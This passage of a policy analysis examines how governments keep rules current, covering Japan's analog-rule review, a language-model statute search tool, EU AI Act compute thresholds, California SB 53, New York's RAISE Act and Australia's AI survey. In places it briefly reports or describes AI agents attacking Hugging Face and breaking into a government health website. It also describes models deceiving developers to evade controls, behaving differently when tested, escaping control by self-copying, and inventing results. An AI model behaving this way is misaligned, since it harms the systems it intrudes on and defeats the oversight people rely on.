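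Officials can also keep adding harms to the list. Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports can reveal harms that experts did not think of, and Surden's questions about falling costs can help identify harms that haven't happened yet. This works only if somebody keeps doing it, and most of these checks were done once. Gutierrez's articles stop in early 2018. The Joint Committee on Human Rights admitted that "no report can keep pace" with AI and said only that it might return to the subject. Babwah Brennen and colleagues hoped that others would complete a census of American protections and keep it up to date. The business committee has at least planned a series of reports.

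Someone then has to be responsible for the result. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches AI, and none has AI as its main job, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If software flags a worker for discipline without good cause, the data protection regulator can ask whether her employer handled her data lawfully, and the equality regulator can ask whether the software discriminates. If the software just flags people more or less at random, a worker who loses her job may win at an employment tribunal, but no regulator is responsible for noticing that the same software is wrongly flagging thousands of others.

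The central functions of 2023 were supposed to catch problems of this kind. Three and a half years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It asked for a new regulator with its own statutory powers and for the AI bill that ministers had promised in July 2024. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the reply had still not appeared.

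## Searching whole statute books with software, 2021–2026

A gap analysis covers only the harms someone chose to examine. Checking every rule used to cost too much, but software has made it far cheaper. Since 2021, officials in Japan and several American states and cities have searched large bodies of law for outdated provisions, mostly looking for rules that hinder people.

### Japan's analog rules

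In 2021 Japan's government set up a commission to find what it called analog regulations, rules that made people do by hand or in person what a machine could now do. Some required inspectors to check equipment by eye, and others required people to submit data on floppy disks. In an early summary, the Digital Agency, which ran the review, put the review's scope at about 40,000 laws, notices and circulars.

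Officials sorted the provisions by the outdated method each one required. The table uses figures for 30 September 2025 from the Digital Agency's progress report *アナログ規制見直しの取組状況* (2025).

| Method in the rule | Provisions found | Needed revision | Revision complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
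| A person stationed at the site | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| In-person training | 627 | 597 | 585 |
| Notices posted on paper | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| Visiting an office to read documents | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and other named media | 2,095 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other requests from business | 43 | 43 | 39 |
| Total | 12,205 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

The government's usual figure of about 10,000 provisions excludes those in notices and circulars. The review counted 9,671 on that basis, of which 6,406 needed revision. Ministries had finished revising 6,279 of these.

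Ministries often completed a revision by explaining in a notice that a rule allowed a new method, without changing the rule's text. For example, they explained that remote patrols count as the patrols required by the water supply rules.

Most revisions needed no tests. But for 1,043 provisions, many of them safety rules, ministries first wanted evidence that a technology could match a human inspector, according to expert committee minutes published as the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (Part 3)* (2025). The agency organised tests for 457 of the provisions and left the other 586 to the ministries. The ministries decided that about 38 per cent of those 586 needed no test after all, in some cases because the only technology involved was a video call.

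Some tests showed that the old method was weak. In the city of Machida, engineers examined the pipes of three public buildings with X-rays and endoscopes and could see rust inside that an inspector looking at the outside would miss.

The agency put the results into a "technology map", a chart that matches each type of rule with technologies that could do the same job. Red marks show technologies that failed their tests. The agency expected a linked catalogue to list 218 products by the end of March 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform, Part 4* (2026). The committee then judged its aims largely achieved and closed, and the agency stopped updating its *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard* in September.

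Since late 2022 the agency has also checked new bills before they reach parliament. The Digital Agency's slides, *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025), report that 27 of the 59 bills in the main session of 2025 contained 140 analog provisions. Ministries agreed to allow digital methods for 136. They kept the other four because people under inspection might otherwise avoid the check or destroy evidence.

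Local governments have made less progress. By March 2025, only about a quarter of the 1,788 had started or finished reviewing their own rules. The agency has given them a spreadsheet tool that searches the rules for keywords in about a day, which used to take staff weeks or months. It is also testing generative AI for the harder step of deciding what to do with each rule.

### A language model that reads the code

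Keyword searches work well for finding rules that mention floppy disks, but badly for finding provisions that create crimes, because legislators word crimes in many ways. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, a Stanford University tool that uses a language model to read the provisions.

STARA first splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words. Many passages make no sense alone. For example, one subparagraph of US law contains only a phrase about savings from moving agencies into a new corporation. The sentence begins elsewhere in the section, with a requirement that the president send Congress a plan. STARA therefore adds headings, legal definitions and missing parts of sentences to each passage.

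The user then describes what to look for, and a model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually picks out several thousand candidates. The model checks each one against the criteria, marks it as relevant or not, and writes an explanation.

Surani and colleagues compared the results with three lists that people had compiled:

| Search | Items on the human list | Share of the list found | New items found | Share of results correct |
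|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| Reports that US agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

The last column is approximate because it is based on a random sample of 50 results from each search. The lists were also known to be incomplete, and a keyword filter may miss the same oddly worded provisions that human searchers missed. The attached context clearly helped, since with good instructions but no context, only 76 per cent of the supposed crimes in a sample were real.

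*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a survey that takes federal lawyers more than six months to compile. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. STARA scored 83 per cent, against 64 per cent for a commercial tool from LexisNexis and 58 per cent for one from Westlaw.

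Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually omissions in the lawyers' survey. The survey listed ten states whose laws let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. STARA found nine of the ten, and five more that the lawyers had missed. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. But Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's errors, so that figure is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores. The same Stanford laboratory built both the tool and the test.

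### What officials did with the lists

San Francisco used STARA to find every report that its laws require city departments to write. It found 528, and the city could change 488 of them by ordinary legislation. Lawyers then asked each department which reports it still produced and whether they served any purpose. In June 2025 the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) proposed deleting 140 and simplifying 34. One of these was a report on newspaper racks, due every two years, although the city had just removed its last rack. The lawyers proposed no change to 64 per cent of the 488, including reports on how the city spends borrowed money. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) says the project led to legislation streamlining over a third of the reports.

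The laboratory has since searched 500 million words of state law for the same kind of duty. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* that California agencies may never have filed about 30 per cent of the recurring reports they owe. Four Maryland agencies recommended dropping nearly 20 per cent of their recurring reports. In July 2026, partly because of this work, New York's governor ordered state agencies to remove obsolete requirements.

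An unread report wastes money, but a report can also be the only source of figures on whether a law works. The email rule had no such report. A department that finds a report tiresome is poorly placed to decide alone whether to keep it. San Francisco's lawyers and legislators at least reviewed the departments' suggestions.

### Virginia counts requirements

In 2022 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, told state agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by a quarter. In 2025 he added AI agents to the effort in a pilot. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of Virginia, called the pilot the first of its kind. StateScoop reported that the software would scan regulations and official guidance, flag contradictions and redundancies, and suggest new wording.

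The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) counted 335,511 requirements at the start and said agencies had streamlined 35.7 per cent of them. Most of the streamlining happened before the AI pilot. Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) reported that the figure was already 26.8 per cent when Youngkin signed the order.

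The office counted each thing a regulation said people "shall" or "must" do, and gave partial credit for loosening a requirement. When a licensing board cut the training that cosmetologists need from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it got credit for removing a third of a requirement. The housing department relaxed limits on the height of stairs because it thought the limits added cost without much safety. It may have been right, but the count would have fallen by the same amount if the new stairs were dangerous. Virginia did, however, require a cost-benefit analysis of every change.

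There was little evidence on AI-assisted simplification when these projects began. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) noted that one US state claimed to have used AI to eliminate a third of its code, and that nobody had systematically evaluated the accuracy or risks of doing so.

### Which way the searches looked

Japan, San Francisco and Virginia searched mainly for rules that burden someone. Japanese law requires the government to keep regulation from hindering the use of new information technology, and Japan's review had a category for requests from business but none for requests from people who had lost a protection. The review's expert committee set a wider goal in 2022, which included reassessing risks as new ones appeared, but the published totals measure only the removal of obstacles.

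The Stanford work on unfiled reports came closest to finding protections that don't work. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports that federal agencies must make public and found only 42 on the official website. They could find this failure because they compared the legal duty with a record of what agencies had done. But new technology did not cause the failure, and the remedy officials discuss most is to drop the duty.

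Daniel Ho, who directs the laboratory, told the Daily Journal that the tool could also find laws that discriminate by sex. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Ruth Bader Ginsburg had research assistants spend months on such a search. Using the tool this way would help people whom the law fails, but it would still rely on wording, because a discriminatory provision usually mentions sex in its text.

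An unstated assumption leaves no words to search for. A search for "180 days" would find the email rule, but the rule's text contains nothing about the price of storage. To see the problem, a reader must work out why Congress chose 180 days, what had to be true for the choice to make sense, and whether it is still true. None of this is in the statute. The reasons may appear in committee reports or court opinions, but STARA's published searches covered only codes and city resolutions.

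Accuracy is also harder to measure. Surani and colleagues could score their tool because people had already listed federal crimes, but there is no comparable list of broken assumptions. Testing a model on an old failure such as the email rule would prove little, because the answer is probably in its training data. A fairer test would have the model predict which current rules will fail, then wait to see whether they do.

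### A proposal for the opposite search

A government that wanted to find lost protections could keep a record for each safety rule. What follows is a proposal, not a description of an existing system. The record would state the rule's purpose, the assumptions it depends on, and an indicator for each assumption, meaning a number that would change if the assumption stopped being true. Here are three examples:

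| Rule | Purpose | Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials need no warrant for email older than 180 days | Protect mail that its owner still cares about | People abandon mail they leave in storage | Share of older messages that owners still open |
| EU cars must meet a carbon dioxide limit in a laboratory | Reduce emissions on the road | Test results follow real driving | Gap between test results and on-board meters |
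| An inspector may check a site by video | Catch dangerous defects | The video is genuine and shows the whole site | Defects found on surprise visits to sites that passed by video |

The third example shows that modernising a rule can add an assumption, in this case that software did not generate the picture. An inspector who walks around a site does not need that assumption. The four Japanese provisions that still require a visit suggest that officials had a related worry about concealment.

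A language model could draft these records from the statute, its committee reports and the court cases about it. People who know the subject would then correct the drafts, as San Francisco's departments did with the list of reports. These reviewers should include people outside the agency and the regulated industry, because both may have reasons to leave out an awkward assumption.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If the software wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of Virginia's original 335,511 requirements, officials would have more than 3,000 false warnings to read. They could start with rules that prevent death or serious injury, and with assumptions that can be checked against an indicator somebody already publishes. Some records might also have to stay confidential, since a list of failing safety rules would interest people who want to get around them.

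Each indicator would also need a level that triggers a review and an official who must carry out that review. Virginia already requires agencies to review every regulation every four years. According to its Office of Regulatory Management, agencies used to skip these reviews or simply assert that the rule was still necessary. An agency would find it harder to assert that a rule was still necessary if its published indicator had passed the trigger level.

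## AI laws that schedule their own revision, 2021–2026

Virginia reviews all its regulations every four years. In recent laws on advanced AI, lawmakers in the European Union and California instead picked out the parts most likely to go out of date and told officials to check them, often by a fixed date. New York gave a new office the power to write further rules.

### The draft that ChatGPT overtook

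The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants would have counted as high-risk, while a spam filter would have faced almost no rules. The scheme tacitly assumed that the maker of an AI system knows what people will use it for. That isn't true of a large language model, because the same model can rank applicants, write computer code or chat with a lonely teenager. The draft had no rules for such general-purpose models.

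Officials began to discuss this omission before most people had used such a model. The Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws, adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament then wrote its own version. *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's guide to the timetable, describes the resulting separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document how each model works and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

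Slow lawmaking helped the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. A version finished by mid-2022 would have needed a major amendment within months.

### A threshold and the power to move it

Lawmakers chose training computation as a proxy for systemic risk. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) to train it. Engineers often estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of word fragments processed in training, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

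The compute threshold has a practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities, because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds as an indirect but objective measure that lets regulators step in early. However, regulators rely on the developer's own figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical means of checking it under the EU Act or the former US executive order. Carmakers also supplied some of the numbers for the EU's old emissions test, whose results stopped matching emissions on the road.

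Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers lawmakers have given it. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is very quick compared with most changes to a law, but the article sets no date for reviewing the threshold and no formula for adjusting it.

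The Commission has known since at least 2025 that the AI Act's threshold for "systemic" models needs attention. That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on plans for an update. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. In July 2026 the EU made more than 40 amendments to the Act but did not change the threshold.

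### How the threshold ages

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

If a model needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, an equally able model would now, three years later, need about 4.4 × 10²³. This uses the central estimate that the requirement halves every eight months, or 4.5 times in three years (10²⁵ ÷ 2^4.5).

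| Halving time | Halvings in three years | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7.2 | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 8 months | 4.5 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Even at the slowest rate in the range, the new model would be well under the threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous ability may differ. It also predates the faster progress of the past three years, which may have shortened the halving time.

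The calculation so far covers only training. Once a model is trained, its developer can also have it use more computation on each question, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose this lets a model match one trained with ten times as much computation, a factor invented for illustration because the real one depends on the task. The training needed would drop again, from 4.4 × 10²³ to 4.4 × 10²² operations, less than 0.5% of the threshold. The developer pays for the extra computation on every question, which is expensive for a service with millions of users but may not deter somebody who wants one dangerous answer.

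*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the computation used to run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes duties based on computation used after training. It also lists three other ways to build a leading model without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. Pistillo and Villalobos had identified these three earlier.

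### Whether to raise it or lower it

The arithmetic suggests lowering the threshold, but the governments pressing for a change want to raise it. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany hoped to reduce the burden on their own companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to set the threshold at 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

Raising the threshold and lowering it both make sense, but for different purposes. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ floating-point operations falls further behind them, so a law meant for the most advanced models has to raise its threshold to avoid covering too many others. But a model that could help a novice make a weapon remains just as dangerous when newer models surpass it, unless defences have also improved. A law meant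 to prevent that help should lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient, because such a model can then be trained with less compute.

This is close to Brownsword's normative disconnection, because the dispute is about what the rule is for. An automatic formula wouldn't settle the dispute. Lawmakers would first have to decide which way the number should move, and then rely on a halving time that could be as short as five months or as long as 14.

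Another part of Article 51 of the Act, published by Prighter, lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could therefore serve both purposes by raising the threshold and designating dangerous small models one by one. But it would have to find them first, and developers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold. The internal note of February 2026 also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone.

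### The first yearly review

The Act's fixed review dates mostly concern two lists, one of banned practices and one of high-risk uses. Under Article 112, the European Commission must assess both lists once a year and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The yearly assessment does not have to cover the compute threshold, and the first scheduled review that clearly covers it is the general one due in August 2029.

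The European Commission can itself add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or policing, and is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a ninth area or a new ban requires legislation.

The Commission delivered its first assessment in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes three sources of evidence:

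1. Officials asked member governments whether the lists needed changes. Most said no, often because they had too little experience of the rules to judge.
2. They ran a public consultation in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses. Slightly more than 10 per cent proposed new bans, and about 20 per cent proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted people who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the lists.
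3. They sorted 3,791 reports from a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100, might have involved a banned practice or a high-risk use, so officials examined these more closely.

The database draws mostly on news stories from around the world, so it misses harms that reporters did not hear about. Its summaries were often too short for officials to tell which rule applied, so the Commission gave only rough proportions. The newest incident was a year old when the findings came out.

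The review found one potential gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The closest bans covered systems that lead people into harmful behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Those bans did not apply to fake nudes because the systems that make them do not change the behaviour of the person shown.

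The Commission put other subjects on a list for further monitoring. One government had asked about chatbots that offer emotional support but are not covered by the rules for medical devices. The Commission answered that existing bans might cover the most harmful ones and that it would gather evidence on the rest. Most of these chatbots did not match any listed high-risk use. Mental health is not one of the eight high-risk areas, so the Commission probably could not add the chatbots by itself. Its first review of the areas is not due until August 2028. Another government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought cybersecurity law covered the risk sufficiently, but it agreed to keep monitoring it.

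### A quick ban and a long delay

The EU closed the gap on sexual images within months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems built to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them without significant technical modification, if the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Because the wording describes a result rather than a technique, it should also cover new kinds of image generators.

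The decision lag, counted from the Commission's findings, was just over six months, compared with almost seven years for the EU's product liability rules. The review explains little of this speed, though. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, announced that members had approved the ban in June, less than four weeks after the Commission delivered its report. Lawmakers must have been working on it already, so the review confirmed a problem they had found by other means.

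The same amending law postponed the rules on high-risk AI. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for companies to follow, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, after lawmakers had agreed to the delay.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply |
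| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made abuse and non-consensual sexual images apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses apply, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply, a year late. First reviews of the high-risk areas and of supervision are due |
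| 2 August 2029 | First review of the whole Act is due |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement is due |

The delay makes the yearly reviews less useful. The Commission has to assess the high-risk list in 2026 and 2027, before companies have to follow the rules attached to it, so it will again have no experience of how well those rules work. The delay also leaves some systems exempt for longer. For example, a hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority is meant to use it.

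### Advice in California, rulemaking in New York

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These larger companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state assessments of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so the law covers some risks before a model has customers.

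If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train three years ago would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ today. A small company could train the new model and fall outside the law because of both the company's size and the amount of computation used.

Lawmakers considered stronger ways to keep the definition current. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed this power, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

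There is a democratic case for that choice, since the definition determines which companies can be fined. But the department can only advise, so if it recommends a new threshold and legislators do nothing, the old one will remain in force, just as the 180-day email rule has remained.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it creates an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to make rules, according to *New York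 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York can therefore update at least some duties without passing another statute.

Both laws could also lose force for political reasons. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a court or Congress set the state laws aside, the provisions for keeping them up to date would also lose effect.

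### Incident reports

Officials need evidence of harm to judge whether a threshold still works, and all three laws require companies to report some incidents. Australia also plans to introduce reporting duties.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, once the high-risk rules apply | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
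| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

The European system is still incomplete. The Commission issued a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025. It had promised guidance on high-risk systems by August of that year, but did not begin consulting on a draft until September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the May 2026 review, says the final guidance had not yet appeared.

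California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. A second ground covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could reasonably conclude that many serious warning signs do not have to be reported.

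Another limitation of the reports is that developers have to file them only for models the law already covers. In California, and for general-purpose models in Europe, a compute threshold largely determines which models those are. If a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations caused serious harm, its developer would normally owe no report under SB 53, so an official checking the incident file would find no evidence that the threshold was too high. Members of the public can report incidents to California's emergency services office, but the same definition applies to their reports.

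According to an analysis by the California Legislature, that office must publish anonymized summaries every year from 1 January 2027. The first recommendations on definitions are due the same day as the first summary. The Department of Technology would do better if it could read the individual reports and also collected reports from hospitals, police and security researchers about incidents involving smaller models.

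### Who has to look, and who has to act

The remaining option, an expiry date, is the only one that forces legislators to vote. The table compares it with the methods used in the EU and California.

| Method | Who starts the review | Evidence | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold with yearly advice (California) | Department of Technology, every year | Recent evidence and developments in AI | The department must advise. Legislators can ignore it |
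| Delegated update (EU threshold) | The Commission, when it sees a need | Changes in algorithms and hardware | Only if the Commission decides a change is necessary |
| Yearly list review (EU) | The Commission, every year | Governments' views, consultation, incidents | It must report, and propose changes "if necessary" |
| Capability trigger (EU designation) | The Commission or its scientific panel | Tests, number of users and similar signs | The panel can warn. The Commission decides |
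| Expiry date | Nobody, since the date arrives anyway | Whatever legislators ask for | Legislators must renew the law or lose it |

A capability trigger comes closest to measuring danger directly, so it still works when developers can train equally capable models with less computation. It is also the most expensive trigger, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. The tests are less useful when models detect them and behave differently. Regulators can make capability triggers and computation thresholds more effective by using training computation to decide which models to test first, and by testing a sample of models below the threshold to see what it misses.

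An expiry date pushes legislators to act, but the whole protection could lapse if they don't. The EU took the opposite approach with the Commission's power to update the threshold, which runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This keeps the power available, but the Commission can hold it indefinitely without updating the threshold.

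Lawmakers could instead let updates take effect by default. For example, California's department could issue its recommended definition as a regulation that takes effect after six months unless legislators pass a law to stop it. A company that wanted to keep an outdated threshold would then have to persuade legislators to block the change. Agreed changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists already take effect in a similar way.

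## Australia's gap analyses and the Medicare incident, 2025–2026

In 2025 Australia had no law on advanced AI, and its government was still deciding whether to write one. Its economic advisers told it to rely on existing law, but most of the 64 experts surveyed by an AI safety charity thought existing measures were inadequate. Both views got an early test ten months after the survey, when an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a government health website.

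### Existing law first

The Productivity Commission made the case for relying on existing law in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an inquiry report dated 10 December. By August it had recommended pausing "mandatory guardrails", the government's plan to impose duties on high-risk uses of AI, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). In December it classed both the guardrails and economy-wide laws such as the EU AI Act as last resorts.

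The Commission's reasons were mainly economic. The government had asked for ways to raise productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than at any time in 60 years. The Commission thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next decade, though it called the estimate very uncertain. It feared that badly designed rules would discourage businesses from developing or adopting AI.

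Put in order, its recommendations give an official these steps:

1. Choose a particular use of AI.
2. Work out how much risk of harm that use adds, compared with the situation without it.
3. Check whether existing rules cover the added risk, if necessary with better guidance or enforcement.
4. If they do not, look for a way to change those rules.
5. If no change would be enough, consider a new technology-neutral rule.
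6. Write a rule specifically for AI only if a neutral one is not feasible or would not reduce the harm enough.

The second step is a useful filter because fraudsters wrote convincing letters before they had chatbots, so only the additional fraud counts in favour of a new law. The Commission also told the government to finish, publish and act on the gap analyses under way, and to start any missing ones immediately.

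However, an official who starts from a use of AI may overlook a model that its developer is still training or testing, because no customer is using it yet. The steps also leave people unprotected while somebody gathers proof of a gap. The Commission planned for this wait more carefully for copyright, where it listed three things for the government to monitor, including creators' income from royalties, and suggested a possible independent review if the problems remained after three years. Its recommendations on other AI harms contain no similar indicators or review date.

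### Sixty-four experts and five threats

Good Ancestors published its survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test, on 19 August 2025. Ten days later, the charity used the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs about Australia's cyber security strategy. The survey's 64 respondents had expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security or law. They judged how well government measures dealt with each of five threats, how likely each threat was to cause harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be.

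| Threat | Meaning | Measures are inadequate | Moderate harm or worse is likely | Harm could be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent attempts the task it was given but makes errors or invents results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently does something its user did not intend or allow | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | People strip the safety features from a model they can download | 86% | 52% | 67% |
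| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | An AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself | 93% | 18% | 74% |

"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55 per cent. Moderate harm started at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

The survey used the method of Britain's national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*. This method rates likelihood and severity separately, so officials can compare rare disasters with frequent, minor harms. Respondents thought loss of control was the least likely of the five threats to cause harm, but more than half thought it could be catastrophic, killing over 1,000 people or costing over A$20 billion.

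The press release from Australians for AI Safety blurred the distinction between how severe a harm could be and how likely it was. It reported that 42 per cent of the experts estimated that, without effective regulation, access to dangerous capabilities would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year or cost over A$20 billion. In the survey, those experts were rating how bad the harm could be if it happened. Only a third of respondents thought even moderate harm was likely within five years.

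### How much the ratings show

The press release describes the experts as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but doesn't explain how the charity chose them. Good Ancestors wants an Australian AI Act and helps organise the campaign that issued the release. People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation from such a group. Two of the three outside contributors quoted in the release work on AI safety or governance.

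The small number of respondents matters less than how they were recruited, because a larger group recruited in the same way would have had the same bias. Even if the 64 had been a random sample, a result of 80 per cent would have had a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the order of threats only a few points apart means little.

Even a perfectly balanced panel would have produced opinions, which are less useful to a lawmaker than legal analysis. The Australian respondents rated "government measures" as a whole, which can include policing and staffing as well as statutes. An "inadequate" rating doesn't identify the statute that fails, the assumption behind the failure or the official who lacks a necessary power. The lawyers who stress-tested British law for the Ada Lovelace Institute looked for such faults case by case.

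Greg Sadler, the survey's lead author, accepted that the medicines regulator could handle AI in medical devices and that the aviation regulator could handle it in aircraft, but said nobody was in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose models. That claim is easier to check than the experts' opinions, because anyone can test it against a list of regulators and their powers.

Sadler also thought the law should place duties on developers. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's model to making car owners install their own airbags. An official following the Commission's steps could reach the same conclusion, but only by choosing to examine the model itself instead of one of its uses.

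### The National AI Plan

The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 (University of Sydney, *Australia's national AI plan released*, 2025). The plan's safety section, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), described the country's existing legal frameworks as strong and "largely technology-neutral". The plan also relied on a new AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology.

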